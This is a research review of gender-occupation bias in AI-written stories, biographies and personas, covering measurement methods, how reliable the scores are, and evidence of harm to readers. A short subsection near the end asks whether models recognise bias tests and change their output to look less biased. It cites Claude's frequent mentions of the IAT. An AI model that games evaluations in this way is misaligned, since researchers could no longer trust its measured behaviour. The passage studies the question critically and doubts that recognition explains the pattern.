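No published profession-gender test seems to cover a model released in 2026, although one may exist. The most recent models in the studies above, OLMo 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all came out in late 2025. Of these, only OLMo 3 has been given a story test about professions, and only in a small version. GPT-5.1 was tested on media scripts and animal stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on animal stories. It is therefore unknown whether the assistants that most people use at the end of 2026 still write most lawyers as women. The test would be fairly easy to run, since Chen and colleagues have published their prompt and a full run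 takes 7,950 short requests per model.

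## How women and men in the same profession are described

A model can write about equal numbers of female and male engineers and still describe them very differently. Suppose it writes 50 stories about women who start coding clubs for girls and 50 about men who repair a failing server overnight. Counting names or pronouns would give women a 50% share, but it wouldn't detect that the stories show women encouraging people and men doing the engineering.

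Such a result is plausible because every later word in a story depends partly on the earlier "she" or "he". If post-training only makes "she" more frequent, the model keeps its associations with "she" and writes more stories that contain them.

### Biographies with and without a stated gender

Mickel and colleagues looked for such differences in texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used 63 occupations: the 60 from the Winogender pronoun test plus software engineer, cook and pilot. They asked the models for a persona or a biography, first without mentioning gender and then with the words "who is a woman", "who is a man" or "who is a non-binary person".

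When the prompt left the gender open, the models wrote about more women than men on average, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 did so more strongly than GPT-3.5. The increase did not extend to manual jobs such as plumber, carpenter and janitor. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced no non-binary people in any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of them. The non-binary share in GPT-4o-mini's output exceeded 1.6%, the US population share that Mickel and colleagues cite, in only 12 occupations. Their labelling rule requires a term such as "non-binary" or "they/them" in the text, so it would miss a character whom the model only calls "they".

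To compare descriptions, the researchers generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out any occupation in which women or men made up less than 10% of the characters, and fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations remained.

The comparison between women and men excludes the most one-sided jobs. For nurses, secretaries and receptionists, the published standard errors are exactly zero in all three models, so each model gave everyone in the job the same gender. The study therefore can't show how these models describe male nurses, because they didn't produce any.

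### The distance between word lists

The researchers first listed the words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. For each word they calculated

z = (ln odds in women's texts − ln odds in men's texts) / standard error

and put the word on the women's list if z was at least 1.96. They made the men's list in the same way with the genders reversed. Before the calculation, they added word counts from a reference text, mostly general English, to both sides. An earlier version of the method, without this adjustment, had flagged ordinary words such as "the" and "be".

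At this threshold, about one in 40 words with no real difference would get onto each list by chance. Mickel and colleagues made a second pair of lists from the texts whose prompts stated the gender, and checked whether the new women's list resembled the first. This helps because words that got onto a list by chance should not resemble the other list.

They represented each word by its embedding and measured how far a list C is from a list T:

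CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ min d(c, t)

Here |C| is the number of words in C, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two words whose embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each word c in C, the formula finds the closest word t in T, and then it averages these smallest distances. This is called the Chamfer distance. The score of a list is the difference between two such distances:

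score(C) = CH(C, list for stated women) − CH(C, list for stated men)

A negative score means that the words are closer to those the model uses when the prompt asks for a woman.

The paper's example uses words from GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers. When the model chose the gender, the women's list included "her", "empowered" and "young", and the men's list included "him", "startup" and "technical". When the prompt stated the gender, the women's list included "awards", "stanford" and "underserved", and the men's list included "opensource", "tackling" and "venture". The researchers remove pronouns before scoring, which leaves "empowered" and "young" for the women. With invented distances, the calculation looks like this:

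| Word | Distance to the closest word for stated women | Distance to the closest word for stated men |
|---|---|---|
| empowered | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| young | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The score is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, so these words are closer to the ones for stated women.

When the user didn't specify a gender, the words the models used for women were closer to those used for women the user had requested, and the words for men were closer to those for requested men, in every occupation and model compared. A doctor whom the model makes a woman is therefore described much like one the user asked to be a woman, rather than as a standard doctor with a randomly chosen pronoun.

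Part of this result may be trivial, though. The paper mentions removing only pronouns at this stage, and the published lists for software engineers still contain names like "Alice" and "Lucas" and the words "female" and "male". Such words would separate the scores even if the descriptions were otherwise identical.

The gap between the scores for women and men was wider in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, and it doubled for software engineers, cooks and chefs. The average change is barely statistically significant (p = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men), and a different set of occupations qualified for each model. The evidence that the pattern became stronger is therefore fairly weak, but there is no sign that it faded as the number of women grew.

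### Empathy, advocacy and basketball

To find out what the words were about, Mickel and colleagues sorted them into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning. In 90% of the clusters, the words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. That figure is less striking given that the lists included only words that were more common for one gender.

Thirty clusters leaned clearly towards one gender in at least three occupations in every model. Most leaned towards women, including clusters with "empathy", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "advocate", "diversity" and "yoga". A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" leaned towards men. One cluster that leaned towards women contained "woman" and "female", and no equivalent cluster leaned towards men. These words state a woman's gender explicitly, as "male nurse" does for a man.

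The word lists for software engineers, which combine prompts with and without a stated gender, show the contrast in more detail. GPT-4o-mini's list for women includes "mentorship", "barriers", "resilience", "imposter" and "syndrome", while its list for men includes "code", "gaming", "github" and "detailoriented". But the list for women also includes "algorithms", "phd" and "stanford", so the texts don't present them as less qualified. Llama's list for men includes "beard", "hoodies" and "introverted", which is also a stereotype.

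The texts about individual women and men overlap a great deal. For example, Llama describes one male software engineer as a "trailblazing problem-solver" who mentors aspiring engineers, although "trailblazing" is on the list of words associated with women.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question on 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than GPT-4o-mini (2024). It asked each model for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, using matched prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Across these pairs, the prompts varied the storyteller (12 roles, such as mother or uncle) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). The researchers planned five stories per prompt from each model, or 67,200 in total, and 62,873 were usable.

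The researchers used published dictionaries to count words related to agency (initiative and achievement) and communion (warmth and care for others). The percentages in the table adjust for small differences in which stories were usable.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
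| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |

When the researchers pooled the models, sons' stories had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. Overall, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons. It was higher in each of the 15 models with enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 49%, so the pattern isn't confined to old or small models.

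The differences are also small within any one story. In a 150-word story, a son gets about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter. Communion words are more common than agency words for both.

Three people also compared 50 matched pairs of stories. Their judgements of warmth matched the word counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. For agency, the correlation was only 0.25, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The extra agency words may therefore not make the characters more active or independent.

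The study's counts cover every character in the story, and a story for a daughter need not be about a girl, so the study measures something different from a profession-gender test. The results also provide little evidence about work. Career words were about twice as common in stories for sons, but the word list had only eight entries and produced 320 matches in the whole collection. The list probably missed a lot, because the three readers could compare the emphasis on work in 13 of their 50 pairs, where the list produced only two matches.

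### Personas in English and Hindi

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), Kumar, Gautam and colleagues had language models play workers in different occupations. A prompt might tell the model to be a female teacher in India with a certain personality and to write a lesson plan. The study covers 50 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and six models, including GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

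The personalities came from two systems used in psychology. HEXACO has six traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the Dark Triad has three, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each trait had a high and a low version for each of two genders, which gives 36 personas per occupation. Three more personas had no personality (a woman, a man and a worker of unstated gender). Across all occupations, two languages and six models, this gives 23,400 texts.

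Each sentence s gets a score from its embedding:

bias(s) = cos(s, male centre) − cos(s, female centre)

The male centre is the average embedding of about 1,000 short sentences with words such as "decisive" and "engineer", and the female centre is the average for sentences with words such as "empathetic" and "caregiver". A positive score means the sentence is closer to the male stereotype. A whole text gets the score of its most extreme sentence, so a text with sentences at 0.02, 0.03 and −0.05 gets −0.05, although two of the three lean male.

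When the prompt specified no personality, the texts leaned male in both English and Hindi, and more so in Hindi for five of the six models. Saying that the worker was a man shifted the texts toward male more than saying that the worker was a woman shifted them toward female. Several personality traits shifted the texts more than the stated gender did, and these traits had larger effects in English than in Hindi.

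Kumar and colleagues conclude that Dark Triad traits amplify gender stereotypes. Machiavellianism and psychopathy raised the male score, but agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness raised it by similar amounts. This is odd because "cooperative" is one of the words that define the female centre. The main results seem to give one effect per trait, so they may combine the high and low versions.

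A male-leaning score also doesn't always indicate a stereotype. If a female carpenter writes decisively about her work, her text scores as male even though it goes against the stereotype of women. The score measures the language in a text, so a researcher testing whether the model stereotypes women would have to compare female and male personas in the same job. In this study, as in the others, the model used more female-coded language for the female personas.

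### Which differences are harms

A statistically significant difference between descriptions of women and men is not necessarily harmful. Mickel and colleagues argue that several of the differences they found are harmful, but some of their arguments are stronger than others.

In the simplest case, a model describes female doctors as empathetic more often than male doctors. This applies a stereotype about women, at least under the broader definition, which includes flattering stereotypes. The researchers also cite evidence that even positive stereotypes can hurt the people they describe.

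On advocacy, they argue that organisations should be responsible for making workplaces fairer, but that the texts present this as a job for women. They cite research in which women and members of minorities report pressure to take on such work. That research also suggests that the texts are partly accurate, and leaving out the barriers that female engineers face could itself be a form of erasure. The harm seems to come from the imbalance between biographies. If those of women keep returning to what it is like to be a woman in the job, while those of men are about the job, readers learn to see men as the norm.

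The argument about awards and inspiration is weaker. Mickel and colleagues connect these words to the idea that success comes from individual effort alone, which draws attention away from unfair institutions. But giving the men more awards would also look like bias, with better reason. Giving both the same number would satisfy both objections, but by their argument it would spread the same misleading idea about success to everyone.

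Yoga and basketball are probably just differences. They follow stereotypes about hobbies, but they don't affect how good an accountant someone seems to be.

The size of a difference also matters, but the study gives little information about it. It reports in how many occupations a cluster was significant, but not how many texts contained the words. If 24 of 200 texts about female accountants mentioned yoga, compared with 6 of 200 about male accountants, the difference would be statistically significant even though 88% of the texts about women didn't mention it. The bedtime stories have a similar problem, because they differ by only half a word, which a parent wouldn't notice.

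### Regard and sentiment

Researchers can also ask whether a model presents women or men more favourably. They can use sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text's language is, but a text with positive language can still present someone badly. In 2019, Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called regard, which rates how favourably a text presents the person it is about.

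In the example sentence "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of some group, the sentiment is positive because of "happy", but the regard for XYZ is negative. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the sentiment is negative, but the regard for him is positive.

One study tested the smallest version of GPT-2 with openings about work, such as "The woman worked as", and about reputation, such as "The man was known for". Three people rated 360 of the completions for sentiment and for regard, which is the opinion a text gives the reader of the person described. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.95 for texts about reputation but only 0.70 for texts about work. Sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words, and the reader's opinion of the person comes from the job itself.

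The researchers then trained a classifier to rate regard and applied it to 500 completions for each group and type of opening. GPT-2's texts about work were more often negative about women than about men, partly because it often described women as prostitutes. Its texts about reputation were more often negative about men. These results are old, and they are also rough because the classifier was right about 79% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences.

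Regard in these texts depends heavily on which job the model assigns. A profession-gender test controls for this by comparing women and men in the same job. Gadhia and colleagues made this comparison and found that post-training lowered regard for both genders in OLMo 3's stories.

High regard doesn't rule out stereotyping, however. A description of a female surgeon as compassionate and inspiring would get an excellent rating. If a model praises women for their warmth and men for their skill, average regard may be the same for both. Regard is therefore more useful for finding contempt than for finding flattering stereotypes.

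### Insults and demeaning completions

Denigration is easiest to measure when it involves offensive words. HurtLex is a list of such words, sorted into categories that include animal names and derogatory terms. A test called HONEST gives a model unfinished sentences such as "the sister should work as a" and measures the percentage of completions that contain a HurtLex word.

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) used HONEST to measure hurtful completions from three small models that are now well out of date. When the prompt mentioned a woman or a man, 14% of GPT-2's completions were hurtful, compared with 7.9% for Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and 3.5% for RoBERTa. With terms for LGBTQ+ people, the figures were 14.6%, 14.2% and 5%, respectively. The first set of figures combines women and men, so it doesn't show which gender received more hurtful completions.

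A list of insults ignores context, so it could flag a story about a vet who treats a pig. The alternative is a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how abusive or disrespectful a whole text is. It can use context but may still miss a polite insult. BOLD's measures include toxicity, sentiment and regard, which Dhamala and colleagues checked against people's ratings.

Recent studies of stories have mostly looked for subtler problems. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) had two small Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-8B write stories about pairs of characters in 87 places, such as a school. By default, the characters mostly helped each other and settled their conflicts. But the smaller Llama model tended to portray women as nervous in legal settings and anxious in healthcare, while it showed men in healthcare supporting a friend.

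Pan and colleagues then told the smaller Llama model to write about conflict and disappointment. The number of traits it linked with women rose from 277 to 524, and the number for men from 167 to 329. Women had about 1.6 times as many as men both before and after the change. The traits also became more negative, especially for women, with unflattering but not insulting words such as "frustrated" and "anxious".

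Assistants probably rarely write open insults now when asked for an ordinary story or biography about a worker. The descriptions in recent studies are mostly positive, often excessively so. But none of these studies reports how often insults occur, and a few hundred texts without insults wouldn't establish that they are very rare. If a researcher searched all 62,873 bedtime stories and found none, the rate for stories of that kind would very probably be below 1 in 20,000.

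Such a search would still miss demeaning remarks that use no offensive words. Someone would have to read the texts to find those, and language models may not yet be good substitutes for human readers. When Muthukumarana and colleagues had GPT Astra-6 compare the same 50 pairs of stories as their three human judges, its agreement with them was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

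## Whether the score predicts how a model behaves in use

A profession-gender score describes what one model wrote in response to one set of prompts. To draw conclusions about harm from the score, a researcher has to assume that it reflects a stable tendency and that this tendency also appears when people use the model. Several researchers have tested the first assumption by changing one detail of a test and running it again. A few have tested the second by comparing results from standard tests with results from more ordinary tasks.

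### How much a share varies by chance

A second batch of stories will give a different share of women even if the researcher changes nothing. If p is the model's long-run share and n the number of texts, about 19 batches in 20 will fall within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Long-run share of women | 20 texts | 75 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±22 points | ±11 points | ±3 points |
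| 21% | ±18 points | ±9 points | ±2.5 points |

With 20 stories, a model that makes half of its accountants women could easily produce 30% or 70% women. Small batches are even less useful when women are rare. A model that makes 5% of its mechanics women has a 36% chance of producing no female mechanics in 20 stories, which would make it look the same as a model that never writes about them.

An average over many jobs is much more precise than the result for a single job. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* uses 75 stories per job, which leaves a margin of error of up to 11 points in the share of women among lawyers. The margin for a model's overall share of women, based on all 7,950 of its stories, is only about 1 point.

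### Rewording the prompt

These margins cover repeated runs of exactly the same prompt, so they leave out the effect of choosing that prompt over another. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) measured that effect in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They reworded sentence patterns from four published bias tests by hand, keeping the meaning similar, and ran the original and reworded versions on RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words.

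In one of the tests, the model reads a pair of sentences such as "The accountant bought a car" and "The woman bought a car" and decides whether the second follows from the first. The right answer is always "unclear". RoBERTa's rates of giving this answer for women and men differed by 11 percentage points. When the sentences were in the passive ("A car was bought by the accountant"), the gap was 17.5 points in the opposite direction.

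In another test, a version of RoBERTa rated how positive sentences about women and men were. Of 40 reworded patterns, 13 gave a different result on whether the model favoured men, women or neither.

The largest changes came from a test of personality traits, which counts how many the model links more strongly with men than with women.

| Sentence pattern | Positive traits linked more with men | Negative traits linked more with men |
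|---|---|---|
| "[person] is [trait]" | 22% | 21% |
| "[person] was [trait]" | 67% | 71% |
| "[person] can be described as [trait]" | 6% | 3% |

Changing "is" to "was" tripled the percentages, so the wording strongly affected how male the traits looked overall. But the percentages for positive and negative traits rose together and never differed by more than 5 points, so the wording had little effect on whether men got the better traits. Comparisons within a test may therefore be more reliable than the level of a score.

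Paraphrasing or resampling a test's sentences can also change which models look more biased. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* for two bias tests, including the pronoun test Winogender.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the wording of a question, though it still affects them. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models made a two-way choice about each of 200 statements, with five equivalent wordings of the question. The choice changed at least once in 17% of cases, but much of this was chance. With three wordings, 10.5% of the choices changed, compared with 6.3% when the models answered the identical question three times. A model's overall score still varied by 5 to 14 points between wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

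*EconEvals* (2025) reports that wording had almost no effect on scores in a test of how patient models are in economic decisions. Differences among the six models explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and differences among the 36 versions of the prompt explained 0.3%. But the versions differed only in the human names they contained, a much smaller change than a new sentence structure.

A researcher can account for the effect of a prompt's wording by testing many versions of it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses 54 versions of each prompt, made by combining different openings, instructions and endings, with 25 texts generated from each version. Its significance tests do not treat the 1,350 texts for each prompt as independent, because related versions can skew their texts in the same direction.

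Suppose a model's share of female accountants averages 50% over all reasonable wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings. A researcher who generates 1,000 stories from one wording will estimate that average to within about 20 points. Generating 20 stories from each of 50 wordings, also 1,000 in total, reduces the margin to about 4 points.

### Changing the settings or the classifier

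Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) varied other parts of a test in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*. They had GPT-2 continue sentence openings about women and men, scored each text's toxicity with a classifier, and divided the average score for women by the average for men. A ratio above 1 means the texts about women were more toxic on average.

| Source of the openings | Ratio after 10 new tokens | Ratio after 50 new tokens |
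|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| HONEST | 1.27 | 1.23 |

GPT-2 looks more biased against women on HONEST than on BOLD when its continuations are short, and less biased when they are long. For 10-token continuations of the BOLD openings, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 made the texts about men more toxic than those about women.

The choice of classifier mattered even more. For GPT-3's 10-token continuations of BOLD openings, the ratio of toxicity in texts about women to that in texts about men was 1.83 with one classifier and 0.85 with another, so changing the classifier reversed which texts were rated more toxic. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several sets of prompts, settings and classifiers side by side, along with human ratings of some of the texts.

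These results probably overstate the problem for counts of women and men, because a character's gender is usually clear, while toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. Gender classifiers mislabel at most a few per cent of stories. Temperature is a more serious concern because it directly affects how often the less likely gender appears.

Current assistants can also be set to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on reduced bias in word-association tests by up to 91%, although the effect depended on the model and the kind of bias. A score measured with reasoning off may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves with reasoning on.

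### Changing the task

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller tested four models on the same 45 occupations in four tasks. The models filled a gap with a pronoun, chose the more likely of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, completed an unfinished sentence with a pronoun, or suggested first names for people in the job. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a straight line to US workforce shares. The table uses these lines to calculate the model's share for a job in which exactly half of US workers are women.

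| Model | Fill the gap | Choose a sentence | Complete the sentence | Suggest names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

Changing the task moved a model's share by 36 to 57 points, compared with only 9 to 19 for changing the model within a task. A researcher who had GPT-4 choose between sentences would report that it strongly favours women, while one who had it fill in the gap would report the opposite.

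The results are less precise than they look. Each pronoun task gave 100 answers per job, but these came from running 20 sentences five times each at a temperature near zero, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. A model could also reasonably respond differently across tasks, because choosing the sentence that is more likely in a typical situation is closer to answering a factual question than suggesting names is.

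All 16 lines slope upwards, so in every task the models assigned women more often to jobs that more women hold, but the strength of this link varied a lot. For GPT-4o, the gap between a job with 90% women and one with 10% would be 60 points when the model completed sentences and 26 points when it chose between them.

### From standard tests to ordinary tasks

None of this would matter much if a standard test still identified the models that behave worst in practice. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues checked whether one does. Their standard test was the one that compares the probabilities of male and female words after openings such as "accountant is". They then had models write three kinds of text about people in the same 40 occupations:

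- Bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job.
- User personas, which are profiles of imaginary customers that companies use when they design products.
- Short paragraphs for people learning English.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Mixtral, three sizes of Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per job and task, and the researchers used the pronouns to label the texts by gender. They calculated three scores. Neutrality is the average distance from equal shares of men and women, whichever gender is ahead. Skew is the average surplus of men over women. Stereotype is the average surplus of the gender that holds most of the positions in the job.

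The rank correlations in the table show how well the standard test predicted the ranking of the models in each task.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. The tasks barely predict each other either, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18 between pairs. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may therefore write unbalanced personas.

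However, the table covers only seven models, because GPT-4's and Mixtral's providers didn't give access to the probabilities that the standard test needs. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful relationship. It supports the claim that nobody has shown the standard test to be a reliable guide to these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the test is useless.

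Lum and colleagues also imagined a developer who uses the standard test to pick the least biased of the seven models. In nine comparisons, the developer's pick was never the least biased model in the corresponding task, but random picks would also miss all nine times with a probability of about one in four. The comparison also treated the lowest skew as the best, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased.

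A perfectly balanced model would get a neutrality score of 0 on the standard test but about 0.14 in a task with 30 texts per job, because each job's gender split would differ from 50/50 by chance. With 64 texts per job, it would score about 0.10, which gives the Flan-PaLM models a small advantage over the others.

The study's appendix compares occupations instead of models, and its results are more favourable to the standard test. For the three Llama 2 models, the researchers averaged the results over ten wordings of the test and ten of each task. Jobs that leaned male in the test also tended to lean male in the texts, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.66, all statistically significant with 40 occupations. Construction workers and carpenters were at the male end by both methods, and housekeepers and receptionists at the female end. Some caution is needed because the correlations were much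 lower, and sometimes negative, when the researchers averaged over the wordings of only the test or only the tasks, and it isn't clear why.

A standard test may predict reasonably well which jobs a model gives to women but be a poor way to tell which model is most biased.

The three tasks themselves only approximate ordinary use. Lum and colleagues describe them as unvalidated and suggest that future tests draw on collections of real conversations such as WildChat. Real requests vary far more than ten versions of one prompt, and many contain details that affect the character's gender.

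Standard tests can reveal a risk without measuring its size. If a model puts nearly all the probability on "his" after "accountant is", it has learned an association that some request will probably bring out, which is a good reason to test the model further. But this result doesn't help anyone choose between models if almost all of them share it, and all six models in OccuGender followed the stereotype. A good score offers little reassurance, because a model can be balanced after "accountant is" and still write only about male accountants in its stories.

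### Whether balanced output means the association is gone

A model that writes about women and men equally often may have lost the association between gender and profession, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for associations that don't show up in a model's answers.

Like the early study of word embeddings, this study adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people are usually slower to make pairings that go against a stereotype. It counted the tokens of reasoning that a model writes before it answers, instead of measuring reaction time. In the test of careers and families, the prompt lists eight men's names, eight women's names, and words for each of the two topics. It then gives a rule, either "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family" or the reverse. The model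 has to apply the rule to a name such as "Steve".

| Model | Average tokens, stereotypical rule | Average tokens, reversed rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 99 | +41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177 | 209 | +18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 108 | +16% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175 | 181 | +3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280 | 213 | −24% |

Four of the five models wrote more reasoning when the rule went against the stereotype. The same four did so in tests that paired men and women with the arts and either mathematics or science. A model can show this difference even if it applies the rule correctly in both cases, so counting its answers would not reveal it.

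Lee and Lai's study doesn't involve professions, and a longer chain of reasoning doesn't by itself affect the user. They suggest that the extra length could make a model's reasoning less efficient or less reliable when a situation goes against a stereotype, but they leave this for future research.

In an experiment by Yachao Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 filled in the blanks in "X are nurses as Y are surgeons". It tended to choose women for X and men for Y, but then labelled such sentences as wrong. A model's stated opinion about a stereotype is therefore weak evidence about what it will write.

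However, finding gender associations inside a model doesn't establish that they bias its output. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana and colleagues examined the internal numbers of a small Llama 3.2 model that was about to write a bedtime story. They could easily tell from these numbers whether the story was for a daughter or a son. But swapping the numbers between the two cases at three points in the model changed the frequency of words about agency and warmth no more than random changes of the same size did. The swap may have been in the wrong place, since other parts of the model could carry the same information.

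Balanced output in a test is good evidence that the model will produce balanced text of the same kind in use. A researcher would need similar results from several quite different tasks to claim that the model no longer associates professions with gender.

### Whether models recognise the tests

Claude's result may have been reversed because it recognised the test and responded differently. "IAT", the usual abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test, appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, equal to 16% of the number of responses that weren't refusals. The term appeared seven times in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and never in that of gpt-oss-20b or Qwen-3. o3-mini's reasoning was not available. The task's connection to bias came up in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models examined.

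This shows that a model can recognize a well-known bias test, but not that recognizing it caused the reversal. Claude mentioned the IAT almost three times as often when the rule went against the stereotype, yet it wrote longer reasoning when the rule followed the stereotype. Lee and Lai conclude that recognition doesn't explain the pattern, and they consider Claude's safety training a likely cause.

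A request for a story about a plumber is much harder to recognise as a test than an instruction to sort men's and women's names. Lee and Lai's study therefore provides little evidence that models change their stories to look less biased. A researcher could check by stating in half of the prompts that the stories are for a study of gender bias. If the share of women in the stories changed, the model would at least be sensitive to the stated purpose. If it didn't change, the model might still have recognised the plain prompts as a test.

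A model can also do well on a published test because its training text contained the test. The sentences in WinoBias and Winogender had been public for years, so Döll and colleagues wrote new ones.

### Reading a single score

Suppose a paper reports that 21% of the plumbers were women in 75 stories a chatbot wrote from one prompt. A reader can be fairly confident that, with the same version of the chatbot, prompt and settings, between about 12% and 30% of the plumbers would be women in the long run. The 75 stories can't be used to calculate a range for other prompts, so the paper would need results from several wordings to support the general claim that 21% of the chatbot's plumbers are women.

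A second chatbot that scores 35% on the same test isn't necessarily less biased than the first. The margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 14 points, as large as the difference, and rewording the test could reverse their ranking.

If the first chatbot makes 92% of its librarians women, there is much better evidence that it links the two jobs with different genders. Chance can't plausibly produce a 71-point gap from 75 stories per job. The broad order of jobs has also been similar across many prompts and tasks, but the size of the gap in other kinds of text is uncertain. A publisher who wants to know how many female plumbers the chatbot would put in its children's books should generate a few hundred stories from the prompts it plans to use.

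## Whether the measured associations harm people

Suppose the publisher runs that test and finds that 21% of the plumbers in its children's books would be women. It then knows what its readers will see, but not whether the stories will change what they think about plumbers, or whether such a change would hurt anyone. The argument from a test score to a harm assumes that both are true, as its third and fourth premises. These premises need evidence, although people who regard a depiction as a harm in itself can do without most of it.

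No one seems to have run the most direct test of harm, which would give groups of readers stories with different shares of female plumbers and follow their beliefs and choices for years. Researchers have instead shown people image search results, had students write with a biased assistant, and recorded the career advice a chatbot gives to girls and boys.

### Pictures of people at work

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, studied the pictures people get when they search for an occupation, as did Metaxa and colleagues in 2021. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) summarises both studies as showing that gender-biased search results can make people's estimates of who does a job more biased and can reduce their sense of belonging. But the changes in the estimates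 were very small.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) did find that search results affected people's beliefs about jobs few people know, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). This makes sense, because most adults have seen plenty of plumbers but may learn about lapidaries only from a search result. A six-year-old may know as little about engineers as most adults know about lapidaries, so stories about engineers could affect children more than adults, although these experiments don't test that.

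A change in belief also isn't always harmful. If someone thinks that 30% of plumbers are women, and a page of mostly male plumbers lowers their estimate to 10%, the new estimate is probably closer to the truth. The result about belonging is better evidence of harm, since feeling out of place in a profession harms a woman even if her estimate of its gender balance is correct.

### Who minds which errors

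Wang and colleagues ran experiments on software that searches photographs for objects, looking for two kinds of harm. A pragmatic harm is a measurable change in people's beliefs about a group, their attitudes to it or their behaviour towards it. An experiential harm is a bad feeling that people report, such as being upset or ashamed.

Wang and colleagues first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans stereotypically associate with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, counted as stereotypes for more than half of those asked. Earlier researchers had treated it as a stereotype when software wrongly saw forks in pictures of women and keyboards in pictures of men. One of the 26 people asked about forks linked them with women, and none of the 15 asked about keyboards linked them with men.

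This supports a broader complaint that researchers often call something a harmful stereotype without checking. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) catalogues such faults, including a bias test that tried to measure stereotypes using remarks that followed a statement about Norwegian salmon. The complaint applies less to profession-gender tests, because some of them use people's ratings of how male or female jobs seem. But those ratings only show that a stereotype exists, not that a story which follows it harms anyone.

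To look for pragmatic harms, Wang and colleagues had 600 people imagine searching the photographs on their own phones. Each person saw eight search results, five correct and three wrong. Depending on the version, the software had wrongly found an oven in three pictures of women, an oven in three pictures of men, or a bowl in three pictures of women. The participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how competent women are and how they felt about women. They also wrote tags and captions for new pictures, as online annotators are paid to do. Such annotations can end up in training data.

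The answers and the tags didn't differ significantly between the versions. This rules out a large immediate effect but not a small one. With about 200 people seeing each version, the study would usually miss a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

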